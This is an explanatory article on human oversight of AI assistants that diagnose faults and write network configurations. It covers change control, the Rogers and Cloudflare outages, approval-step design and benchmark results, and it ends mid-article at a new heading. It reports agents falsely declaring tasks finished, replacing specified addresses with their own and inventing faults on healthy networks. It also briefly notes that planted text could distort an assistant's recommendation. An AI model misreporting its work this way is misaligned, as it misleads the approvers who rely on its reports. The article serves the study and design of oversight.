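# Human oversight of AI assistants that troubleshoot and configure networks

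## Network changes, AI assistants and the human role

Network operators have begun to use AI assistants to find faults and write settings for live equipment. These assistants run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. An engineer types a request in ordinary language and gets back a diagnosis, a list of commands or a finished change. Human oversight means that a person monitors this work and can stop or reverse it when it would do harm. Often this includes an approval step, in which the assistant takes no action until someone agrees. How well this step protects the network depends on how networks fail and on what the approver can see and do.

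### Routers, switches and their configurations

A network carries data in small units called packets. A switch passes packets among machines in one place, such as the computers in an office. A router passes them between networks and picks the path toward a distant destination. Each device follows its configuration, which is a set of settings that specifies its addresses, the neighbours it exchanges traffic with, and the filters for what it may accept or pass on. Routers also use routing protocols to exchange lists of the destinations they can reach. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) does this between the separate networks that make up the internet, while other protocols do it inside one company's network. A setting on one router can therefore change the paths traffic takes through many others.

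Large operators supervise their equipment from a network operations centre, a control room where engineers watch alarms, coordinate repairs and log in to devices remotely, which requires a working network.

On 8 July 2022 the Canadian operator Rogers lost its services and the means of repairing them. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian regulator, traces the outage to the removal of one filter. At 4:43 in the morning, Rogers staff cleaning up configuration files deleted it from the distribution routers, which sit between customers' connections and the core of the network. The filter had kept a large number of internet routes out of the core. Without it, those routes reached the core routers, which ran out of memory and processing capacity because nobody had configured a limit on how many routes they would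 accept. The core routers began to fail within two minutes.

Mobile and fixed-line services shared that core, so more than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not reach 9-1-1. Rogers did not finish restoring service until the next morning. Its engineers could not log in remotely because the management network depended on the crashed core. The company sent technicians to the routers, and SIM cards from rival operators to its sites so that staff could communicate. Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause.

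### Change control before AI

Rogers had a procedure that should have caught the deletion. Engineers call it change control or change management, and it long predates AI. The *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2011), from the US standards institute NIST, lists the usual parts. Somebody files a change request and analyses the likely impact. A designated group, often a "configuration control board", approves or refuses it. Staff test the change before release, only authorised people may apply it, and there has to be a way to return the equipment to its earlier configuration. Afterwards somebody confirms that the change matches what the board approved.

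For example, when a company opens a new office, an engineer writes a ticket to add the office's addresses to two routers and attaches the exact commands. In peer review, a colleague checks those commands against the current configuration. The team then applies the change during a maintenance window, a period scheduled in advance, often at night, when a mistake will disrupt the fewest people. The rollback plan may be just a saved copy of the old settings and a rule for when to reload it.

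Organisations don't put every change through all of this. NIST lets them approve routine types of change in advance, such as a vendor's security patches, provided that staff still test and document each change. Urgent repairs get a faster review, and organisations analyse changes made outside the process after the fact.

Rogers's weak point was how it rated the risk of changes. It deleted the filter in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had first rated the upgrade "high" risk, but its algorithm lowered the rating as earlier phases succeeded, and by the sixth phase it was "low". Changes rated low didn't require laboratory testing, senior approval or extra scrutiny. Xona Partners found this contrary to industry practice, since the success of the previous step doesn't make altering such a filter any safer. The engineers had also made several changes in the same window, so they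 were unsure which one to undo. When an AI assistant has made a long run of good changes, its users will be tempted to underrate the risk of the next one for the same reason Rogers did.

### Assistants that advise and assistants that write

A troubleshooting assistant reads alarms, measurements and settings, then proposes the cause of a fault and a repair. *FaulT-Bench* (2026), a test of such assistants, lists deployments at ByteDance, Meta and Alibaba. It also points to a gap, because developers have built and evaluated these systems using incidents in which a fault existed and the report of it was accurate. People who report network trouble are often wrong about what is broken, and sometimes they report a fault when there is none.

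A configuration assistant turns a request into commands or settings, which are only a candidate change until someone or something applies them. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025) describes such an assistant for people without network training. It looks up the current state of the network, asks the user for missing details, writes the configuration in a vendor-neutral form, runs an automatic check and shows the user the result for review. This last step is awkward, since the reviewer may be someone who needed the assistant because they could not have written the configuration themselves.

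The two kinds overlap in practice, and an operator can give either one more or less authority. In *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) separate proposing an action from executing it. An assistant's output may remain advice, wait for a person's approval or run automatically within a permitted scope. They assign execution to controllers, verification tools and authorisation systems outside the language model, however good the model's proposals become.

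An AI assistant may be unsafe even if it has no power to change anything. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) describes a trial in Tokyo that gave a chatbot to 105 engineers who were building and running ShowNet, a temporary exhibition network of about 700 devices. The chatbot could log in to routers and run commands that read their state, but the researchers had switched off its ability to change settings, to avoid disrupting the network. It still suggested configurations, and some were wrong. When asked for the basic setup of one Cisco router, it assumed the wrong operating system and produced commands with the wrong structure.

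A router will probably refuse commands like those. The greater danger is a command that the router accepts but that does something the engineer did not intend. In the trial's longest exchange, 42 rounds of question and answer, a junior engineer set up a new switch while consulting the chatbot about each command, including the ones for user accounts, remote login and access rules. The software was read-only and could not change the network itself, but the engineer could act on its advice. Nakamura and Eguchi report no outage from this. The model they used, GPT-4.1, is now old, so its mistakes are a poor guide to how often current assistants err. But bad advice from a better model could still reach a live network through the engineer.

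TechTarget's *Why AI in network operations requires human judgment* (2026) reports a talk by Jason Lovelace, a product manager at IBM, at an industry summit in spring 2026. He recommended that junior engineers implement an assistant's suggestions while learning from its explanations, and that senior engineers decide which suggestions, if any, to use. This may work as training, but it is a poor safeguard unless a senior colleague also checks the suggestions, because the engineers least able to spot a bad suggestion would put it straight into effect.

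### Four terms for the human role

The usual phrase, "human in the loop", has at least three origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's responses train the model. A vendor who promises a human in the loop could mean any of these roles.

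Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a clearer test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the process stops. For example, when an assistant writes a new filter for a router, the commands wait in a queue until an engineer approves them, and the router stays as it was if she doesn't. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead by default, and the person can interrupt or correct it. For example, software may move traffic off a congested link by itself while an engineer in the operations centre watches and can move it back. An engineer who has a short time to veto a change is also on the loop, because the change goes live if she misses the message, even though the screen may look much like an approval screen.

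A person can fit either term without doing any good. Oversight is nominal when an organisation has formally assigned someone to review or supervise, but that person is in no position to detect or prevent harm. For example, an approver might receive forty changes at three in the morning, each with a one-sentence summary and no list of the customers who depend on the equipment. She is in the loop because every change waits for her approval, but her approval is no evidence that the change is safe. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes two more versions: the mere observer, who can see trouble but cannot act, and the person with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A change can create a pseudo-option by accident if it breaks the network that the stop command has to travel over.

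In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider this illusion of control the most serious failure of badly designed oversight, because it makes people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

Oversight is effective when a person has the information, time, skill, authority and technical means to detect harmful actions and prevent or reverse them, and does so reliably. An approver has overseen one change effectively if she sees the exact commands and the services they affect, tests the change on a laboratory copy of the network, finds that it would let too many routes into the core, and rejects it. If she can also reach the routers over a separate connection, she has a way to reverse mistakes she didn't catch before approval.

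Researchers judge the effectiveness of oversight in different ways. Sterz and colleagues name four conditions that the person overseeing must meet: power to affect the outcome, sufficient knowledge, self-control (which includes the ability to stay attentive during a dull task) and the right intentions. Gaube and colleagues ask whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe. Oversight of networks has to be judged by its results as well as by the four conditions, because an approver may have every tool and an excellent screen and still miss most of the bad changes. This is why the definition includes the word "reliably".

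Baum and Laux object that an overseer stands outside the process and corrects it, so a person whose approval the process needs is, in that role, part of the process. They accept that the same person can hold both roles, but warn of conflicts of interest and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Their remedies include a second, independent person who reviews patterns across many decisions. The warning deserves attention even if one rejects their strict definition of an overseer. In the assistant that Lin and colleagues describe, the user who makes the request also reviews the answer, and a user who wants the office online by morning has a stake in the commands under review.

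### Why networks are a hard case

A harmful change to a network can look trivial. In January 2026 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, wanted a router in Miami to stop announcing the addresses of a data centre in Bogotá, so its automation deleted a list of those addresses from a set of rules. Herdes and Strickx (2026) explain in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* that the deletion made the rules far more permissive, because the remaining rules accepted any route of the type "internal". On that make of router, the type includes every route that Cloudflare passes around inside its own network. The router announced these routes to its neighbours, and other companies' traffic began to arrive in Miami, where filters discarded up to about 12 gigabits of it per second. The link between Miami and Atlanta became congested. An operator reversed the change by hand 25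 minutes after it took effect.

Herdes and Strickx write that the change "looks innocent at a glance". Anyone who reviewed it as a list of differences would have seen only intended deletions. To object, the reviewer would have had to think about the text that remained and know how one manufacturer interprets one word in it. The change also harmed networks that Cloudflare does not run. A month later, the company made another error with distant effects. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a change to its handling of customers' own addresses that unintentionally withdrew some customers' routes to the internet.

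Most large networks mix equipment from several makers, and the same goal is configured differently on each. Lin and colleagues compare how Juniper and Cisco routers steer traffic toward some groups of links and away from others. Juniper's configuration uses names and the words "include" and "exclude", while Cisco's uses numerical codes. The rules also work differently. If an engineer includes several groups, Juniper accepts a link that belongs to any of them, but Cisco requires the link to belong to all of them. A reviewer who knows only one maker's equipment could approve a translation that looks faithful but behaves differently. Lin and colleagues also estimate that even eight simple switches have more than 1,000 settings to keep track of.

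Network staff often know things that nobody has written down. *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026), a working draft for an internet research group, gives this as a main reason to keep a person involved. A recommendation can be correct in form and still unsafe because it relies on old measurements, misreads local policy or ignores a maintenance window. Planned work, exceptions for particular customers and how much risk the local team accepts may not appear in any data the assistant can reach. For example, a hospital may have asked that its link stay untouched until Monday, and only the shift leader remembers the call. This is a strong argument for review by someone with that local knowledge, such as the shift leader. An approver in another city who never heard about the hospital's request would add little that an automatic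 check could not.

Careful review takes time, and there is very little during a fault. Customers are offline while the reviewer reads, so spending an hour checking a good repair prolongs the outage. Approving a change too quickly can make the fault worse or its original cause harder to find. Review arrangements that work for planned upgrades may therefore fail during outages, and vice versa.

Cui and colleagues ask how to make human review "a meaningful control step rather than a procedural confirmation". One way to test whether the review of a network assistant's changes meets that standard is to suppose the assistant had proposed the Rogers or Cloudflare deletion, and ask whether the person approving it would have stopped it, given what their screen showed and the hour at which they were working.

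## From a plain-language request to a network change

A configuration assistant turns a request into a candidate change in four steps. It reads the request, gathers measurements and documents about the network, forms a plan and writes the commands. A troubleshooting assistant works in much the same way, but its plan starts with a diagnosis. Many current assistants are "agents", meaning they run commands, look at the results and go back a step if something is wrong. Each step has typical errors, many of which produce a change that looks normal.

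A hotel manager might type "stop the guest network from reaching the payment servers". This request needs one line of configuration, but that line is easy to get wrong.

### Reading the request

The manager's sentence contains no addresses, and no language model can identify from its training which machines this hotel means by "the guest network". The Wi-Fi in the conference rooms may or may not be part of it. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in building Xumi, a system that writes access rules from plain-language requests. In its example, a university wants to block ChatGPT in its "exam areas" during finals. A model's training covers how websites work but not which addresses the exam areas use, so Xumi supplies a table of local names and addresses, which somebody has to keep current.

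Their models also made up details. When a request covered all traffic that uses TCP, the protocol behind most web and email traffic, a model could invent specific port numbers. When a request covered all traffic, a model could narrow it to TCP because the earlier requests had all concerned TCP. With the table and careful prompts, GPT-4o interpreted 98.5% of requests correctly for a campus network and 90% for a cloud network before anyone corrected it. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones probably invent fewer port numbers, but they would need the table just as much.

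Group names cause a related error. *NetInspector* (2026) gives the example of two contradictory policies, one for the address 19.16.1.1 and one for "dorms". The model reported no conflict because it could not link the address to a dormitory. In other cases it reported conflicts that did not exist.

Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* that even a model that never invented anything would have to guess when a request is ambiguous. An assistant can ask the user for missing details, as Lin and colleagues' assistant does before it writes anything, but only if it notices that they are missing.

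### Gathering measurements and documents

Suppose the assistant finds that guests use 10.20.0.0/16 (every address beginning with 10.20) and that the payment servers use 10.50.8.0/24 (every address beginning with 10.50.8). It also finds a rule that permits guests to reach all of 10.50.0.0/16, which includes both the payment servers and a login page at 10.50.1.10 that guests must open before they can use the Wi-Fi.

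Any of this information may be out of date. If the payment servers moved last month and nobody updated the inventory, the assistant will write a syntactically correct rule that protects 256 unused addresses, and the router will accept it.

The assistant can also fetch the wrong material. Lin and colleagues' assistant refreshes its record of the network for each query, then selects the parts whose meaning seems closest to the request. In their experiments, the quality of the configuration depended heavily on this selection. A search for "payment servers" might return the settings of a similarly named test system, so the change would target the wrong system. The search might also miss the hotel's policy that guests must always be able to reach the login page if that policy is in a document about Wi-Fi. Or the assistant might find the policy but misread it, for example by applying one building's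 exception to all of them.

An AI assistant cannot read everything on a large network. *RoutingBench* (Ding, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with more than 300 data centres, each with over 10,000 devices, whose configuration files mostly run to more than 5,000 lines. The files of just over 300 routers exceed a million tokens (the units in which models process text), which was the most that any model tested could take in at once. An assistant on such a network therefore has to choose what to look at, and whatever it leaves out cannot affect its answer.

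### Diagnosing a fault

If the manager had written "the guest Wi-Fi keeps dropping", the assistant would have had to diagnose the problem before planning a change. *FaulT-Bench* measures how well agents diagnose faults when the report may be wrong. It has 200 scenarios on eight emulated networks, which run real routing software on virtual devices. The researchers ran three agents, two built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one on GPT-5, three times each on every scenario.

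The agents did well whenever a fault existed. On accurate tickets, they averaged between 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1 on a score that combines the accuracy of the diagnosis with the quality of the explanation. Tickets that blamed the wrong device or the wrong cause barely changed the scores, because a real fault leaves traces, such as a missing route, that contradict the ticket.

The agents did worse on the 72 scenarios where nothing was broken, reporting a fault in 11%, 16% and 24% of the runs in which they gave an answer. In the logs of these false alarms, they usually disproved the complaint, then kept looking until they found some harmless oddity to blame. The agent with the highest rate was the one that had extra playbooks for tracking down faults.

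Vague tickets made false alarms much more common. The researchers rewrote the false reports in several styles, and when they removed both the reporter's certainty and every address and device name, the false-alarm rates rose to between 34% and 74%. The agent that reached 74% also ran out of time in about half its runs. Confident but false claims caused few false alarms by comparison, since an agent can check "the port on router 4 is failing" and find that it isn't, but "something is wrong with the internet" contains no specific claim to check.

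The researchers wrote the tickets themselves, and another language model graded the answers, so the exact rates may not carry over to a real helpdesk. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and it matters for oversight because a repair for a nonexistent fault may be technically correct, and an approver who reviews only the repair has no reason to question it. It would help to make the assistant state its evidence that something is broken, and to get an address and a time from the person who complained.

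### Writing the guest-network rule

To fulfill the hotel's original request, the assistant now has to write one rule and choose where to put it. A router checks each packet against its access rules from top to bottom and applies only the first match. Three candidate changes look reasonable. Every rule in the table applies to guest traffic (10.20.0.0/16).

| Candidate change | Order of the rules | Guest to payment server 10.50.8.20 | Guest to login page 10.50.1.10 |
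|---|---|---|---|
| Late deny | permit 10.50.0.0/16, then deny 10.50.8.0/24 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Broad deny | deny 10.50.0.0/16, then permit 10.50.0.0/16 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Narrow deny | deny 10.50.8.0/24, then permit 10.50.0.0/16 | Blocked | Allowed |

The late deny never takes effect, because every packet it could match has already matched the permit. The manager would believe the payment servers were safe even though nothing had changed. The broad deny protects the servers but also blocks the login page, so no new guest can get online. Only the narrow deny does what the manager wants.

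All three pass a syntax check because their rules and addresses are valid. Testing whether a guest can reach a payment server would expose the late deny rule, but the broad deny rule would pass. To catch the broad one, someone has to think to test the login page, which the request doesn't mention.

The narrow deny rule can still fail if the assistant puts it on the wrong device. Ding and colleagues explain in their work on Xumi that a deny rule has to sit somewhere on every path the traffic could take. If guests can reach the payment servers through two routers and the assistant changes only one, guests can still reach the servers through the other. Inventing an interface is a less dangerous mistake, because the router will normally reject a command that names a port it does not have.

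Overlapping rules like the hotel's are common. Mondal and colleagues examined 237 access lists from a large cloud provider and found overlaps in 69; 48 of those lists had more than 20 overlaps each. On a university campus with 11,088 lists, 37.7% contained rules that overlapped and disagreed. Excluding cases where one rule's traffic lies entirely inside the other's lowers the campus figure to 18.6%, but the hotel's narrow deny and old permit are such a case.

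Their answer is a prototype called Clarify. A language model writes the new rule without regard to the existing ones, and the user checks a short formal description of it. Separate software then looks for an example that the router would treat differently depending on where the rule goes, shows the user both results, and asks which one they want. In the hotel, the example could be a packet from a guest's phone to 10.50.8.20, which the router would block with the new rule at the top and allow with it at the bottom. The manager can answer without understanding rule order. Each answer rules out half of the remaining positions, so even a list with 100 overlapping rules would take at most seven questions.

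Clarify is far from a finished product. It handles rules about routes rather than access lists, can place a new rule only at the top or bottom of a list, and was tested on a small made-up network. The method is also better at catching a rule in the wrong position than one that is too broad. If the assistant had written the broad deny, the manager might see the same example packet, give the same answer and lose the login page. The manager could prevent this only by noticing "10.50.0.0/16" in the formal description.

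Xumi instead searches for conflicts between the new rule and the old ones. It would flag both the broad deny and the narrow one, because the existing rule permits the traffic that each would block. The request is meant to block something that used to work, so software cannot treat every conflict as a mistake. Xumi therefore prompts the operators to specify which existing traffic they want to protect, and someone at the hotel has to name the login page.

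All the addresses above belong to IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, but many networks also run the newer one, IPv6. A rule written for 10.20.0.0/16 cannot match an IPv6 packet. If guests' phones and the payment servers also have IPv6 addresses, and no other filter stands between them, guests can still reach the servers. The manager almost certainly wants both IPv4 and IPv6 access blocked but would not think to say so. A good assistant would check whether the payment servers have IPv6 addresses, and either add a second rule or state that the change covers only IPv4.

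### How often assistants configure networks correctly

Routing is harder to configure than a single access list because the settings on several devices have to be consistent. Politis (2026), in *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations*, gave three free chatbots the same diagram of two connected networks with three routers each, and pasted their first answers into emulated Cisco routers. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3, got everything right. Gemini 3 Flash passed routes out of each network but did not pass the other network's routes in, so the four inner routers lacked routes to four of the six destinations they needed. Mistral's chatbot ran a routing protocol on an interface where it did not belong, omitted the exchange of routes and changed the identification numbers shown in the diagram. One attempt per chatbot is too few to rank them, but the results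 show that plausible commands can produce a network that only partly works.

Agents, like engineers, usually revise their first answer. In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) let agents read the current settings, change them, run diagnostic commands and try again, for up to 20 turns. Each agent got 480 tasks, made from 96 templates, on emulated networks running real router software. An agent passed a task only if the finished network passed every hidden test of its behavior. The researchers tried each model with and without a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before it acts.

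| Model | Tasks passed, thinking off | Tasks passed, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.3% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.6% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.2% | 73.8% |

The agent with the best result, 85.2%, passed 96% of the individual tests, so some of its failures were near misses. A near miss still leaves the operator with a broken service. Runs in which an agent declared the job finished when it wasn't are more worrying for an approver. This happened in 3.3% of runs for the best agent, up to 14.8% for the other DeepSeek agents, and 46% for Qwen3-8B with thinking on.

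Liu and colleagues sort the failures into four kinds. Some agents did not know a protocol or command. Some kept running checks without acting on the results until their turns ran out. Others gave up after an unexpected message, which is largely why DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse with thinking on. In the fourth kind, which is the hardest to spot, the agent replaced details it had been given with its own. In one case, it swapped the task's 192.168 addresses for a neat scheme beginning with 10. The result was internally consistent and would have looked fine to anyone who did not compare it with the request.

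More than half of the stronger agents' actions were checks, and one successful run shows why. The agent had set a preference for one route, then added a setting for another route on the same interface. The router accepted both commands, but the second silently replaced the first. The agent noticed that traffic was still taking the old path, reread the configuration and fixed it. As with Cloudflare's deletion in Miami, a person who only read the commands could easily have missed the problem.

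Repairing a broken network is even harder, partly because the repair may damage something that worked. In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) built 231 broken networks, with up to 754 devices and eight simultaneous faults, and asked nine models to repair each one in a single answer. The best model fully repaired 25% of the networks.

The same four researchers then gave models the tools of an agent and tried the same 231 networks again. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, compared four models: GPT-5 mini, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B. They scored each repair by counting requirements, such as "router A can reach this destination":

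- Fix score = fixed ÷ (fixed + still broken + newly broken)
- Regression score = newly broken ÷ (fixed + still broken + newly broken)

Suppose a fault breaks 100 requirements, and a repair restores 60 of them but breaks 5 others. The fix score is 60 ÷ 105, or 57%, and the regression score is 5 ÷ 105, or about 5%.

GPT-5 mini did best, with a fix score of 45.2% and a regression score of 4.4%. When it could also run a verifier, software that works out how the changed network would behave, its regression score fell to 1.3%, but its fix score also fell, to 40.8%. Asadli and colleagues suspect that the feedback made the model more cautious. For Qwen3.5-9B, the verifier improved both scores, and the regression score fell from 5.6% to 2.9%. These percentages count requirements rather than repairs, so an operator cannot tell from them whether a regression score of 1.3% came from a little damage in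 many repairs or a lot of damage in a few.

These were small or mid-priced models, and stronger ones have come out since. *RoutingBench* used a stronger one, GPT-5.4, for a different task, predicting how a change would alter the path of traffic. With purpose-built search tools, the agent was right 99.5% of the time for single changes inside one data centre, even with 50,000 routers. When several changes affected the same traffic, accuracy fell from 99.5% with 20 routers to 79% with 50,000, often because the agent considered one change and ignored another. For traffic between data centres, it fell from 96% to about 74% as the networks grew. On a production network, the agent scored 92% within data centres and 73% between them. Better models will presumably raise these numbers, but for now the predictions are least reliable for large, complicated changes, where reviewers most need help.

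An assistant's reliability depends partly on the interface it uses. In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) gave one model the same task through two interfaces. The task was to add two sites to a customer's network, move two and remove one. Through the ordinary command line, the model failed all six runs, each time reaching its 40-step limit with about 85% of the connections in place. Through a structured service request, which other software translated into commands and checked, it succeeded in all six runs, taking about three steps. Six runs per interface is a small sample, and a fixed form cannot express a change its designers did not foresee. Still, operators may improve an assistant's reliability more by restricting how it acts than by waiting for a better model.

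### What the test networks leave out

NetConfArena's tasks run on small networks that each use one manufacturer's equipment, and none of the tasks involves undoing a change. Its tests check for unwanted effects only when the request explicitly forbids them, so an agent could pass every test and still break something outside the task. In the hotel example, the broad deny rule would pass this kind of test because nobody told the agent to leave the login page alone.

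Real networks also have far more settings that can conflict. Bracciale and colleagues estimate that a production network has between 100,000 and a million configuration items. They filled their test network with about ten types of service, each with thousands of items, so that a careless agent could break something. None of the runs damaged another customer's service. They attribute this to the test network, which kept each customer's traffic in a separate routing table, and expect services with shared settings to be more vulnerable. The hotel's single list of access rules is one such shared setting.

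A handful of clean runs is weak evidence of safety. By a standard rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *n* runs, the true rate of damage could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Twenty clean runs are compatible with damage in 15% of runs. It would take about 300 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 300,000 to show that it is below one in 100,000, the standard that Bracciale and colleagues consider right for telecom networks.

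Above all, test networks lack people with unstated expectations. A benchmark needs a correct answer, so its designers have to write down what the network should do. Most organisations, including the hotel, have never done this.

### Which errors need a person

Software can catch an error when the information that exposes it is already in some system. It can reject an invented interface by checking the device, and detect the deny rule placed too late by computing that no packet will match it. It can compare the inventory with the live network to find payment servers that have moved. Liu and colleagues propose an automatic check for whether a command overwrites addresses that the task specified, which would catch the agent that redesigned them.

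Software can list everything that guests would lose under the broad deny, including the login page, but it can't determine which losses the manager intended. That takes someone who knows what the login page is for. Similarly, software can discover that the payment servers have IPv6 addresses, but it can't determine whether the manager meant to include them.

Other errors don't show up in the data. Suppose somebody connected the pool bar's card reader to the guest Wi-Fi because the staff network didn't reach that far. The narrow deny rule would then pass every test and still stop the bar from taking payments. A bartender could have prevented this by mentioning how the reader was connected.

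Once someone has supplied such knowledge, the hotel can record it. A rule such as "Guests must be able to reach 10.50.1.10" is easy to write as an automatic test that software can run on every later change. The reviewer then has more time for questions that nobody has answered yet, such as whether the card reader should be on the guest network at all.

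## What the approver sees and decides

The assistant has written the hotel's narrow deny rule, and an engineer at the company that maintains the network must decide whether to put it into effect. Her decision depends on what her screen shows and which responses she can choose.

### The review step in the July 2026 draft

Cui and colleagues describe an approval step in the July 2026 version of their Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months and is not a standard. In their framework, software first checks the syntax of the assistant's commands and whether the assistant has permission to issue them. The approver then receives the commands with a confidence score, the main reasons for the recommendation and a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts. If the assistant had too little recent data, the system lowers the score and records why.

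The approver verifies that the result fits the goal, complies with regulations and the operator's policies, and creates no security problem. For the hotel, she would check whether the rule keeps guests away from the payment servers, whether guests can still reach the login page, and whether the change allows any access that was blocked before. If she finds a problem, she documents it and corrects the commands. Then she approves, rejects, modifies or defers the change.

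Deferring may be the approver's most useful choice here. The pool bar's card reader looks like any other device on the guest Wi-Fi, so her screen is unlikely to show that it belongs to the hotel. Guests have been able to reach the payment servers for months, so she can probably wait a day and ask the manager whether any of the hotel's own equipment uses that network.

The sample data format for these decisions in the draft's appendix leaves out "defer" and has no fields for the reasons, the evidence or the forecast. A developer who implemented only this format could show the approver some commands and a score, but give them no option to defer.

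An approver who edits a change by hand can introduce errors that the software checks haven't covered, because those checks run before her review. For example, if she mistypes 10.50.8.0/24 as 10.50.0.0/16, she recreates the broad deny that cuts off the login page. Her edited version should go through the same checks again.

Cui and colleagues leave open how to make review more than "a procedural confirmation", what evidence to present under time pressure, and how an approver should request more. A good first test is whether the approver can realistically do anything but approve. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written justification, or if nobody is responsible for finding out what a deferred change is waiting for, approvers will approve most changes whatever the screen shows.

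### Five views of one change

The approver could see the assistant's summary, the exact difference between the old and new configurations, a computed list of which systems would gain or lose access to each other, the evidence and how old it is, or a forecast of what would happen if nothing were changed. The table compares how well each would reveal three possible errors in the hotel example.

| What the approver sees | Deny rule placed too late | Deny rule too broad | Payment servers have moved |
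|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's summary | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Exact difference | Visible if the display includes the older rules above it | Visible to someone who knows the login page's address | Hidden |
| Computed change in access | Obvious, because nothing changes | Visible, because guests lose the login page | Hidden |
| Evidence and its age | Hidden | Visible if it includes the login-page policy | Suspicious if the inventory is old |
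| Forecast if nobody acts | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

The summary does worst because it would probably read "blocks guests from the payment servers" in every case. The model that made the mistake also wrote the summary, which may describe the intended change rather than what the commands do. A survey, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), argues that a language model is rarely the right tool to "decide truth" about the state of a network. It is better at gathering evidence and passing proposals to software that can check them.

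A diff shows exactly what changed, but the approver has to work out the consequences. Many tools show only the changed lines and a few around them. In a list of 200 rules, a permit rule that makes a new deny rule useless could be far above the lines the approver sees. Cloudflare's deletion in Miami was similar, because the text that remained made the change dangerous.

Calculating how the proposed edits would change access saves the approver from working it out herself. It also reveals omissions that a list of edits cannot show. For example, if the edits are meant to block guests from the payment servers but miss a second path or IPv6, the result will show that guests still have access, provided the calculation covers the whole network and both IPv4 and IPv6.

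The result can be too long to read. The broad deny blocks 65,536 addresses, and an approver could miss the login page in a full list of them almost as easily as in the summary. A useful display would show that the manager asked to block 256 addresses and the change blocks 65,536, then list the named services among the additional addresses. Those names come from the inventory, so the display is accurate only if the hotel's records are. If the payment servers have moved and the records haven't been updated, it will report that guests can no longer reach them, even if they can.

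The approver needs to know how old the evidence is. Cui and colleagues want each measurement and document labeled with its source, scope and time of collection. For example, if she sees "Payment servers: 10.50.8.0/24, inventory last updated in March", she has a reason to check that the addresses are still correct. She should also be able to open the original record, because an attacker could plant misleading text in a device's measurements or in a document that the assistant reads. That text could distort both the recommendation and the explanation she uses to judge it.

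The forecast reveals none of the three errors, but it helps her decide how long she can wait. Cui and colleagues give the example of a forecast that packet loss will rise by a certain percentage within a certain time. For a troubleshooting assistant, the forecast might also help her spot a repair for a fault that does not exist, since leaving a healthy network alone should do no harm. But if the model that wrongly diagnosed the fault also writes the forecast, it will probably predict harm anyway. A trend in the measurements themselves would be better evidence.

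### Why a confidence score is weak evidence

Cui and colleagues suggest a score from 0 to 100 to indicate how reliable a recommendation is, but they concede that such scores alone are "insufficient". One problem is that the score has no agreed meaning. A score of 95 could mean the chance that the router accepts the commands or the chance that the change does what the manager wants.

Suppose the operator settles on the second meaning and finds from its records that 95% of changes with this score work as intended. Out of 1,000 such changes, 50 would still be wrong, and the approver could not use the score to identify them. The operator would also have to collect new records after switching models.

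The score can't reflect a problem that the assistant has no sign of. An assistant that relies on an outdated inventory may give a very high score to a rule that protects 256 unused addresses. Lowering the score when data is missing helps only if the system detects the missing data. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested also sometimes reported that a job was finished when it wasn't, which is a reason to distrust their assessments of their own work.

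The score also doesn't measure possible damage. A 5% chance of breaking the guest Wi-Fi may be acceptable, but a 5% chance of disconnecting 12 million customers is not. Cui and colleagues call for research on how to show uncertainty about the model and about its data, along with the results of checks and the operational impact. In the hotel, the approver would learn much more from "inventory five months old, login page not tested, all guests affected" than from "95".

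### Confirming the request before the commands exist

Catching a misunderstanding takes less work before the assistant writes anything. Lumi, a system that Arthur Jacobs and colleagues presented in 2021, picked out the important terms in a request, restated the request in a structured language close to English and asked the operator to confirm the restatement. *OSS-GPT* (Mekrache, Ksentini and Verikoukis, 2025) points out that Lumi's technique for picking out terms could not cope with typing errors or requests in different languages. Large language models are much more flexible about wording, but they can still misunderstand what someone wants.

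Newer systems, including Lin and colleagues' assistant and Clarify, still check with the user. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* places this clarification before planning.

A restatement is more useful when it adds details the manager can check. If the assistant replies "You want to block the guest network from the payment servers", she will say yes, because she has just typed that. A better version would be "Block every device on the Lobby, Rooms and Conference Wi-Fi from the three card-payment servers, and leave the login page available." She can then notice that the conference rooms shouldn't be included, or that there is a fourth server.

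Her agreement only shows that the assistant understood the request, and the assistant could still put the rule in the wrong place. After the assistant has written the commands, separate software should describe their effect without using the request, so that any mismatch between the two descriptions is visible.

### Tying an approval to what the approver saw

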